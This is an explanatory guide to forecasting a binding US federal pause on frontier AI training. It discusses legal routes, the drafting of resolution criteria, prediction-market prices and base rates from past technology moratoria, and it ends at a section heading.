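# Forecasting a government-imposed pause on AI development: which signals to watch and how to weigh them

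## What a government-imposed pause would be and who could order one

A government-imposed pause on AI development is a legally binding measure that stops companies from developing AI systems above a stated level for a stated time. It differs from a company's own decision to hold back a model, which the company can reverse at any time, and from ordinary regulation, which lets development continue under conditions. The debate concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and most of the leading developers are under United States jurisdiction. By early December 2026 no government had ordered such a pause, but calls for one had spread from open letters to the US Congress.

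### What a pause could stop

Building a frontier model takes months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. Developers first collect data. In pre-training, they run enormous quantities of text, images or other material through the model and adjust its internal connections until it has a broad base of knowledge. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers, which takes less computing power and more human labour. They then combine the model with other software and deploy it, either within the company or to customers.

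Outsiders see little of how AI developers use their own models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is about models that do "privileged tasks" for their developer, such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining core systems. If a government banned only the release of new models, a company could still use those models to build their successors.

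Pre-training is the easiest stage to stop because it requires so much hardware. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Officials can find and inspect large data centers, but they would have far more trouble policing every small cluster that could run a copy. Ordering a company to delete a dangerous model would not solve this problem, because nobody could prove to a rival state that every copy was gone. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers argue for a halt, but the difference in hardware does not depend on that position.

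Proposals for a pause often limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes prohibiting runs above 10^24 operations. The workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) objects that AI would keep improving under a cap, because better data and algorithms also raise performance. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress divides the compute needed for a given capability by between 3 and 60 each year, or by about 1.3 to 2.8 over three months. A short pause on large runs would therefore hold back much of the progress but not all of it, and a pause of more than a few months would also need restrictions on research, which are much harder to enforce.

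The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Unless a pause covered those too, developers could keep improving the models they already had.

### How the demand grew

The best-known early demand for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the companies to agree to this among themselves, but if that could not happen quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". The request did not cover all AI research or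 products already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 30,000 people had signed by September 2023. The companies did not heed the letter, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), and no government stepped in.

In October 2025 the same institute released a much shorter statement, which more than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best human minds, until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Five Nobel laureates signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump.

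A forecaster should treat the two requests separately. The 2023 letter named a model and a minimum duration, so anyone could have checked whether the halt had happened. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on systems that did not yet exist, to be lifted only when two loosely worded conditions were met. A law modeled on the 2025 statement might not affect any training run already under way.

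Elected politicians took up the idea seriously in the late summer of 2026. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports that in August Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause and threatened action in the Senate if they refused. On 3 September he announced a bill, becoming the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Less than three weeks later, several company heads had called for a coordinated slowdown, President Trump had rejected it, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas had unveiled the bill's text, which would pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The proposal now had sponsors who could vote for it in Congress, which neither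 open letter had achieved. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

### Who could order one

A pause could come about by several legal paths, or routes, and each depends on the consent of different people.

| Route | What it would be | Whose consent it needs |
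|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | A federal statute against training above a stated level | Majorities in the House and Senate, usually with 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature; or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto |
| Executive action | An order from the president or a federal agency under a law already in force | The president or the agency's head. Congress need not vote, but judges can block the order |
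| State law | A statute in a state where developers work, such as California | The state legislature and normally the governor. Congress can override the result |
| Court order | An injunction against named companies | A judge, in a case brought by someone with the right to sue. Higher courts can suspend it |
| International agreement | A pact in which states undertake to halt training at home | Every government that joins. For a US treaty, the president and two-thirds of the senators present |
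| Action by China | A law or directive binding developers in China | The leadership of the Communist Party |
| Action by the EU | An order under the EU's AI Act, or a new law | The European Commission for an order; the European Parliament and most member governments for a new law |
| Action by the UK | An act of Parliament | A majority in the House of Commons, which the government normally commands |

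Executive action has the closest precedent. In June 2026 the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that it had to rely on export control law because the country had no AI-specific safety law. The ban showed that a president can act without a vote in Congress, but it fell well short of a pause on development because it only briefly covered two existing models from one company.

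Judges can overturn a pause as well as order one, and they do not always agree. When the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military use of its models, the company sued. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Developers would very likely challenge a pause in court too, so its length would be uncertain even after it was ordered.

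State and European laws have so far required less than a pause. California's SB 53 obliges developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models and to submit quarterly summaries, according to Charnock and colleagues, but this falls far short of requiring them to halt work. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research institute's commentary on the experts' report of the same name. Under the act, the Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn, but a California company that lost European revenue as a result could still continue training.

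The international route matters even when forecasting only an American pause. Scher and colleagues consider American and Chinese consent essential because most frontier development happens in those two countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, but they concede that the political will for an agreement does not exist yet. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, resisted a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Talks between Washington and Beijing could therefore change the chances of Congress passing a pause, so forecasters cannot simply add the probabilities of the separate routes.

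### Probability, odds, base rates and calibration

A probability estimate is a number from 0 to 100 percent that expresses how strongly someone expects an event. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. If a commuter's train was late on 20 of the last 100 working days, the base rate is 20 percent. That is also a sensible estimate for tomorrow if the commuter knows nothing else. A warning of heavy snow should raise the estimate, perhaps to 50 percent.

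Odds are another way to express the same judgement. They are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. At 20 percent, the odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. At 50 percent they are 1 to 1, so the snow has multiplied the odds by four. For unlikely events, odds and probability are nearly equal; a probability of 2 percent corresponds to odds of about 0.0204.

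Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose the commuter writes down an estimate every evening for a year. If the train is late on about one in five of the mornings that got 20 percent, those estimates are well calibrated, but if it is late on half of them, they are much too low. One late train can't show whether a 20 percent estimate was too low, because events with a 20 percent chance do happen.

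There has been no earlier pause on frontier AI, so forecasters have to take the base rate from moratoria on other technologies. People can reasonably disagree about which of those are comparable.

### Who needs the forecast, and what distorts it

A developer can use the probability of a pause directly in planning. If a halt would cost a company $10 billion, the expected loss is $200 million at a probability of 2 percent and $2 billion at 20 percent. The smaller figure might justify some legal advice, while the larger one might justify changing the schedule of training runs.

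Investors have to make the same calculation from outside. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic closed a funding round at a valuation of $965 billion and filed a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026, and that three days later its institute urged the world to preserve the option of a temporary pause. In the prospectus, made public in October, the company warned that its stance on safety might bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Investors can't infer a probability from this warning, because lawyers list remote risks along with likely ones, and by Nolan's count the company spent about 94 of roughly 300 pages on risks.

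Campaigners have limited money and need to know whether a federal bill, a state bill or a lawsuit offers the best chance. Officials need to decide when to start preparing. To enforce a pause, they would need to know where the chips are and what companies are doing with them, and Barnett argues that this gets harder as hardware spreads. A ministry might reasonably start preparing when the probability of a pause is 5 percent, if preparing early costs much less than improvising later.

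Most of these people also have strong wishes about the outcome, which bias their forecasts. Someone who wants a pause tends to see each new signatory or bill as the start of a larger movement, while someone who would lose money from a pause is tempted to dismiss the same events as symbolic. Fear can bias a forecast in either direction, since one anxious investor may refuse to think about a pause at all and another may see signs of one in every congressional hearing. Some people also have reasons to state a probability they don't believe. A campaigner may attract supporters by saying a pause is close, and an executive may calm shareholders by saying it is remote.

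The 2023 letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, according to the Future of Life Institute, but it did not lead to a pause. That count would have misled supporters who relied on it, and sceptics who then concluded that the idea was finished would have been badly surprised in September 2026. Forecasters can make it harder to count only the welcome news by writing down in advance which events would raise or lower their estimate, and by roughly how much.

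## Writing a forecasting question that can be settled

Forecasters need to decide what they are estimating before they list the events that would change their estimate. The question "Will there be an AI pause?" has no single probability. On 10 October 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket put a 40 percent chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Manifold, where people bet with play money, has shown 23 percent for an international moratorium before 2034. Metaculus, which pools volunteers' forecasts, has shown 9 percent for a US-Chinese agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. A journalist could report any of these numbers as the chance of an AI pause, but they don't contradict each other because they concern different events.

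The word "moratorium" can mislead. Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) is about a freeze on AI regulation, which is close to the opposite of a freeze on AI development.

Resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question resolves as yes or no, are supposed to remove doubt about the outcome. *Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls them small print and reports that traders have coined a rude word for someone who correctly predicts an event but loses the bet on a technicality.

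### The reference question, clause by clause

The question used from here on is:

> Will a binding US federal measure stop at least two developers from training models above a stated threshold for at least 90 consecutive days, beginning between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028?

A measure is binding if a developer that ignored it would break the law. Statutes, presidential and agency orders, and federal court injunctions all qualify, as does a treaty once it has legal force inside the country. Requests and threats to withdraw government contracts do not qualify, because a company can legally refuse and accept the consequences. The word "federal" excludes state law. California could stop several developers at once, but that needs a separate forecast because different people would make the decision.

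The measure has to stop training because a ban on release alone would let developers continue their internal work. A ban on new pre-training runs is enough, even if developers can keep refining existing models.

Lawmakers could set the threshold by computing power, which is the easiest to count, but models trained under any fixed limit would become more capable as algorithms improved. A capability threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided, follows the danger more closely, but somebody has to test for it, and often the model must exist first. Lawmakers could also forbid developers to let AI systems carry out the research that improves their successors, which outsiders would find hard to check. Nobody knows which of these Congress or a president would choose. If the question specified, say, 10^26 operations, it would resolve as no even if a capability-based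 ban halted every American laboratory. The reference question therefore accepts whatever threshold the measure states, provided that the measure stops runs that were under way or due to start within the 90 days. Without that condition, a limit far above anything that anyone planned to train would count as a pause.

Requiring at least two developers to stop is enough to exclude a dispute between the government and a single company, like the one between Anthropic and the Department of War. A requirement that every developer stop would be too strict, because a single exemption would make the question resolve "no" even if the halt were nearly complete.

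The 90-day minimum is a matter of judgement. A company could handle a two-week interruption by rearranging its schedule, but it would struggle to hide a three-month one from customers and investors. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause twice as long. Only days when the measure is in force count. If Congress ordered a one-year halt and a judge suspended it after 40 days, the answer would be no, unless a higher court revived it for a full 90 days.

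The period in which a pause could begin falls within Donald Trump's term, which runs until 20 January 2029. It also matches, within a few days, the two-year term of the Congress that convenes on 3 January 2027. With a later deadline, forecasters would have to guess who wins the 2028 election and what the winner thinks of AI. A pause that began after 22 October 2028 would still have to continue under the next president to reach its ninetieth day, and that president might lift it first. The answer to the question might therefore not be known until 30 March 2029.

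### Who decides, and on what evidence

Even short, plain questions need someone to interpret them. The law firm Steptoe describes two markets on who would perform at the Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during the halftime show but had no microphone. Polymarket decided that this was a performance, while Kalshi, an American exchange for betting on events, read its terms more conservatively. Traders had put more than $47.3 million through the Kalshi market alone.

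Under rules Kalshi filed with its federal regulator, the exchange decides how to divide the money fairly when nobody can determine an outcome. That may satisfy traders, but forecasters testing their calibration need a yes or a no.

A secret order would make the question harder to judge. The government did not disclose its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so the public learned of its contents from the company. A judge who required the text of the order might have had to conclude that no order had been issued.

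For the reference question, forecasters should name in advance a judge who has no stake in the answer. The judge decides from the published text, court records and the developers' statements about which runs they stopped. If the text is secret, a statement from an affected developer and confirmation from a federal official are enough. If the matter is still unclear on 30 June 2029, the answer is no.

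### Testing the wording on hard cases

Forecasters can find gaps in a question by trying it on events that nearly qualify, preferably before any of them happens.

| Event | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A two-week order takes released models offline | No | It is too short, and it leaves training alone |
| The government asks a company to stagger a release | No | The company may refuse |
| One company halts training voluntarily | No | No law prevents it from resuming |
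| A moratorium on building data centers | No | Developers can train in the centers they have |
| A permanent ban on superintelligence that stops no current training | No | It becomes a yes only if it later stops two developers' runs, starting within the dates |
| A cap on the rate of capability growth | No, with an exception | Slower training is still training |
| A licensing backlog that halts training in practice | Yes | Training without a licence is illegal, whatever caused the delay |

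The first two cases come from the same episode. The Miami Herald, relaying a report by Axios, writes that the Trump administration tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the models. The June order did take them offline, until the company restored global access to Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. The request and the order had similar aims, but only the order bound the company, so the question requires a binding measure.

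Voluntary halts are harder to judge when companies stop because of a threat. Suppose the president announces that an order is ready, and two companies stop training that evening to avoid it. If the president never signs, the question still resolves no. Counting halts made under pressure would require the judge to decide why each company stopped, and company statements are poor evidence of that. The rule does exclude some halts that people could reasonably call government-imposed.

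Whether the exception for a growth cap applies depends on how the cap works. A rule might let each developer raise its score on an official test by a fixed amount per year. If two developers used up their allowance by August and could not lawfully train anything stronger until January, the cap would have stopped them for more than 90 days, and the question would resolve yes. If they could instead train more slowly all year, it would resolve no.

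A licensing backlog counts as a pause only if the law requires a licence to train. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced shortly before December 2026, would require approval before a company can release an advanced model. A backlog under that act would delay releases but not training. Some proposals would prevent a backlog. Under a framework proposed by OpenAI, developers could release a model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

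There is a precedent for counting practical effects. After betting had begun on the Manifold question about the ten-year freeze, its creator had to rule on a provision that did not formally ban state laws. The creator decided that a punishment so severe that no state would risk regulating AI would count as a ban. That reading is sensible, but people who had bet on the literal wording learned of it late.

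### How existing questions handle the same choices

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher (not the Barnett of *The Closing Window*), wrote one of the earliest questions of this kind after the 2023 open letter. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* carefully specifies who must act: the president by executive order, Congress by statute, or a federal agency by binding decision. The measure must also define a large training run, for instance by the model's number of parameters (adjustable values).

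The question is much looser about what must happen. Requiring permits for large runs is enough, and so is penalizing developers that skip certain safety requirements. The restrictions have no minimum length, and the government only has to commit to them, not put them into effect. The deadline was 1 January 2025, and the question resolved as no five days later. That is slightly stronger evidence about pauses than it looks, because even a licensing law that never delayed a run could have counted.

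Under the terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the contract pays out if any of four companies (xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind) pauses "development or training on any model", or "any other AI research", for safety reasons. Read literally, this would include one company suspending a single experiment for an afternoon, provided that one of the companies or The New York Times, the contract's named sources, reported it. The terms also don't say whether the pause must be voluntary. If the government ordered a halt because it feared an accident, lawyers could argue over whether the company had paused "for safety reasons".

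The Metaculus question sounds similar but is stricter. It required OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic to announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, and to cite safety. Halting one model would not have been enough. The question set no minimum length for the pause, so a one-day halt announced in a press release would have counted. Even a six-month halt would not have counted unless the company announced it.

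| | Manifold (Barnett) | Kalshi | Metaculus | Reference question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | US federal government | One of four companies | One of three companies | US federal government |
| What must happen | A commitment to restrict large runs | A pause in any training or research | An announced pause of all runs above some size | A halt to training above a threshold |
| Companies affected | No minimum | One | One | Two |
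| Minimum length | None | None | None | 90 days |

### What a loose clause does to the probability

Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a copy of the Kalshi contract, stood at 13 percent for a pause before 2027. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) stood at 2.5 percent among 85 forecasters. The word "any" may not explain the whole fivefold gap, because Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* copied the Metaculus criteria and showed 12 percent. The Kalshi and Metaculus questions also have different deadlines, the prices may come from different months, and the sites attract different people, so a gap between two sites is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

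Two Manifold questions with the same author and deadline make a cleaner comparison. *Will a country ban advanced AI systems before 2027?* excludes licensing requirements and stood at 20 percent. *Will any country officially ban or heavily restrict the use of advanced* also counts licensing with severe limits and stood at 32 percent. Only five people had traded on the first and ten on the second, so these figures are rough.

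Several loose clauses together have a larger effect, because each one multiplies the probability. Take some invented numbers. A forecaster gives a 24 percent chance that the federal government will stop some frontier model, in any way and for any time, during 2027 or 2028. The forecaster expects half of such orders to reach training and not just release, half of those to cover two or more developers, and half of those to last 90 days. The probability of a halt that meets all three conditions is

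0.24 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 percent.

Removing the condition on length would raise the answer to 6 percent. Removing all three conditions would raise it to 24 percent, eight times the original, with no change in the forecaster's view of the world.

A forecast is harder to interpret when the question's resolution depends on someone's discretion. Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* asks about an intentional global plateau in AI lasting at least 12 months, and its creator calls the resolution "necessarily subjective". One commenter asked whether it would count if China invaded Taiwan, partly to slow American technology, and destroyed the island's chip industry. The creator replied that it might, and that nobody should feel confident about the eventual ruling in such a case. The market's 24 percent probability is therefore partly a forecast of the creator's opinion.

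### A nested set, from weak to strong

A single question gives little information when the answer is probably no. Forecasters can learn more from a series in which each event includes the one before it. All four events below must begin between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028.

1. *Approval.* A binding federal measure forbids at least one developer to release or train a frontier model without the government's permission.
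2. *A halt to one model.* A binding federal measure actually stops at least one developer from releasing or training a particular frontier model, for however short a time.
3. *A halt to training.* The reference question resolves yes.
4. *An international halt.* The reference question resolves yes, and China stops its own developers during the same 90 days under an agreement with the United States.

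A stronger event cannot be more likely than a weaker one that includes it. Every future with an international halt of this kind also has an American halt to training, so the fourth probability cannot exceed the third, and so on up the list. Giving 5 percent to the international halt and 2 percent to the American one is a mistake, but an easy one to make, because a detailed story about a summit and a treaty can feel more plausible than the simple statement that training stops.

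This works only if the wording is exact. If the first question asked about an approval system covering all frontier models, a yes to the second would no longer imply a yes to the first, because a president can halt one model without such a system, as happened in June 2026. Dates matter too. Manifold has shown 5 percent for an international pause on large runs in effect on 1 January 2028 and 23 percent for a moratorium before 2034. These are compatible because the moratorium question allows six more years. The 9 percent for a US-Chinese agreement to "limit" development could also be higher than the probability of the reference question without either being wrong, because a limit might let most training continue.

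Giving the government the power to stop AI models is different from using that power. Under one bipartisan bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, includes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If Congress passed only those powers, none of the four questions would resolve yes until an official used them. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would resolve the first question yes as soon as it took effect. It would do much less to produce a yes on the third, because developers could keep training while they waited for approval.

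## Setting a starting probability from past moratoria

To get a base rate for an AI pause, forecasters need a reference class, the set of past cases they count. Few laws have stopped private companies from developing a new technology, so a class limited to those laws would be almost empty. Counting every occasion when an authority stopped something risky would give a large class, but it would include cases like food recalls, which are little help in predicting how Congress would treat OpenAI. The ten cases below fall between these extremes.

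| What stopped | Who stopped it | Trigger | Trigger to order | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | US, British and Soviet governments, by matching pledges | Fallout, notably from a US test in February 1954 | 4½ years | About 34 months |
| Two types of recombinant DNA experiment, 1974 | Scientists, voluntarily | First gene-cloning experiment, 1973 | About a year | 7 months |
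| Federal money for human cloning, 1997 | President Clinton | News of Dolly the cloned sheep | 8 days | No end date |
| Deepwater oil drilling, 2010 | US Interior Department | Deepwater Horizon blowout | 37 days | 26 days, then 92 under a second order |
| Germany's seven oldest reactors, 2011 | Federal and state governments | Fukushima accident in Japan | 4 days | Three months planned, then permanent |
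| Federal money for some virus experiments, 2014 | White House | Safety lapses at federal laboratories | About 4 months | 38 months |
| New fossil-fuel permits for some cryptocurrency mining, 2022 | New York State | Fears about emissions | Over 2 years | 2 years |
| Boeing 737 MAX flights, 2019 | Federal Aviation Administration | Second fatal crash | 3 days | 20 months |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | Leak of users' data | 10 days | 4 weeks |
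| Federal money for dangerous virus experiments, 2025 | President Trump | Suspicions about the origin of Covid-19 | About 5 years | Until officials replaced the existing policy |

Almost none of these would count under the reference question. No law enforced the nuclear pledges, and the biologists stopped voluntarily. Clinton's order and both orders on virus experiments withheld federal money, so a privately funded laboratory could legally have continued. New York's moratorium came from a state government, and Italy's regulator restricted only one company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did bind an American manufacturer for 20 months, but its order applied only to Boeing and grounded finished aircraft, and the company kept building new ones until January 2020. Germany's order was foreign and closed old power stations.

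The remaining case is the drilling moratorium, which followed the explosion on 20 April 2010 that killed 11 workers, according to the appeals opinion in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013). On 27 May, President Obama announced a six-month halt to new permits at depths over 500 feet and to drilling at 33 existing exploratory wells, according to PBS NewsHour's *New Orleans Judge Blocks Deepwater Drilling Ban* (2010). More than a dozen companies sued, and on 22 June a federal judge blocked the order. He thought the government had not shown that one rig's failure justified stopping every deepwater rig. AI developers could make the same argument against an order that stopped the whole industry after an accident at one company.

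The Interior Department then issued a second moratorium on 12 July. It had the same effect as the first, but an appeals court eventually ruled two to one that this was not contempt of court (Winston & Strawn, *Hornbeck Offshore Services Decision*, 2013). On 12 October the department let drilling resume for companies that could certify compliance with its safety rules (Department of the Interior, *Salazar*, 2010). The first order would have failed the reference question's 90-day test, and the second would have passed it by two days. However, the second order stopped companies from drilling wells, which is quite different from stopping them from developing a technology.

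### Accidents people saw and accidents they feared

Regulators moved fastest after highly visible disasters. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the crash in Ethiopia in March 2019. Angela Merkel's government announced the reactor shutdowns four days after the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima plant, although no German reactor had failed. An AI disaster abroad might therefore be enough to prompt the US government to order a pause.

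A single disaster does not always lead to a moratorium, however. The first 737 MAX crash killed 189 people in October 2018, but the FAA grounded the plane only after a second crash had killed 157 more and China and the European Union had grounded it. Officials may also act against only the company involved. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests in the state but did not stop other companies' tests.

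Disasters may also matter long afterwards. The research group AI Impacts has studied technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but did not. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, but the author is unsure how much such events cause opposition and how much they merely give opponents a good example.

Moratoria have usually come more slowly when the feared harm had not yet happened. Biologists first cloned genes in bacteria in 1973, and some worried that altered microbes might spread disease or cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were giving bacteria resistance genes they did not already express, and linking genes from animal viruses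 to plasmids, the small rings of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria. Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines in July 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored them, but no federal bill on the subject became law.

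The halt to nuclear testing took longer still, and an accident alone did not bring it about. In 1954 fallout from an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and alarmed the public. Eisenhower was interested in a halt but reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted to keep testing (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Two events in 1958 ended the stalemate. In March the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its own tests unilaterally, and in August a conference of experts from both sides reported that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests. Eisenhower offered a one-year halt the day after the conference ended.

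Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) reported that Soviet tests continued for a few days after the halt was due to begin. The moratorium then held for almost three years without a treaty, although the Pentagon pressed throughout for new tests. By July 1961, Americans favoured testing by two to one in a Gallup poll cited in the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, during the Berlin crisis, and carried out 31 tests in three months. The verification report is probably the most useful part of this history for forecasting an AI pause that depends on China, because Washington could not easily have accepted a halt it had no way to check. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating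 the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

Cloning is an exception to the slow pattern. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly on 24 February 1997, and eight days later *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (Clinton, 1997) barred the use of federal money for cloning people. No disaster had happened, but the order was easy to issue because it needed no vote and hardly anyone was asking for the money.

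The two orders on gain-of-function research, experiments that make a virus more dangerous or more transmissible, fall between the fast and slow cases. In the summer of 2014 American officials disclosed that federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom, though nobody fell ill. In October the White House stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and it did not lift the pause until December 2017. In May 2025, after years of argument over whether Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory, Trump suspended federal funding for gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a stricter policy, with the suspension to last until they did.

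### Orders and statutes

Presidents and agencies, not Congress, imposed every federal halt in the table. Congress tried hard to pass one on cloning. The Center for Public Integrity counted some 44 bills on the subject introduced within about seven years of Dolly the sheep. The House passed a ban by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001 (Johnson 2001, *Human Cloning*) and another by 241 to 155 in February 2003 (*Cloning*, an archived summary of that Congress's bills), but both died in the Senate.

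Few legislators wanted cloned babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) explains that the House passed bills that would have banned both, while a rival Senate bill would have allowed cloning for research. Similarly, senators might agree that nobody should build superintelligence and still fail to agree on which training runs to forbid.

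Congress found it easier to withhold money. Since 1996, its annual spending bills had included a clause, the Dickey Amendment, that barred federal health funds for research that creates or destroys human embryos. A similar clause would have little effect on AI developers, who mostly spend money from investors and customers. Some state legislatures went further than Congress. By April 2006, 13 had banned reproductive cloning, and six of those had clearly banned cloning for research as well.

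The longest halt described by the Congressional Research Service came about almost by accident. Federal rules required an ethics board to review publicly funded research on in vitro fertilisation. The government dissolved the board in 1980 and never appointed another, so no project could get approval until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. An AI licensing law could cause a pause in the same way if nobody staffed the licensing office. AI Impacts adds that regulators have a reason to refuse approval, because they get blamed when something they approved goes wrong and seldom get credit when it proves useful. AI Impacts is unsure whether AI regulators would have the same incentives.

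Statutes take longer to pass, but they are harder for courts to overturn. A German court ruled in 2013 that the emergency shutdown order for the Biblis nuclear plant had been unlawful, but the reactors stayed closed because parliament had passed a law in the summer of 2011 shutting them permanently. New York's cryptocurrency-mining moratorium took two attempts to pass the legislature, and Governor Kathy Hochul waited more than five months before signing it. The law barred the state from issuing new permits to fossil-fuel plants that powered certain kinds of mining, but miners with valid permits or a grid connection could continue operating.

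### What the halt would cost

The 2010 drilling moratorium affected an established industry, whereas nobody had built one on recombinant DNA in 1974 or on human cloning in 1997. WBUR's *Obama Administration Lifts Drilling Moratorium* (2010) cites a federal report which estimated that the moratorium had temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs in the Gulf region. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010) reports that Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana senator from Obama's own Democratic Party, blocked his nominee for budget director in protest. The administration lifted the second order about seven weeks before it was due to expire. Frontier AI is worth far more than Gulf drilling, and senators from states with large data centers would have similar reasons to object.

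Governments sometimes halt the use of a technology even when doing so is expensive. The grounding of the 737 MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion. But it followed two crashes, and everyone knew it would end once a repair satisfied the FAA. It would be harder to say what should end a pause on AI.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked at three cases where the forgone benefits seemed enormous: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to offset warming) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The benefits at stake ranged from hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, so a large total benefit does not guarantee that a technology goes ahead. But much of that benefit would have gone to the public through cleaner air, a cooler climate or fewer deaths, and no company could have charged for all of it. AI Impacts considers this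 the main reason to doubt that its cases show people giving up something they had a strong incentive to pursue, and it expects AI's profits to be easier to capture. AI developers therefore have more to lose from a pause, and more reason to lobby and sue.

A halt to training would cost less at first than the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which stopped airlines from using planes they already had. Under the plan that Barnett examines, companies could keep running their existing AI systems, so customers would miss only the next model.

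### The moratoria that never came

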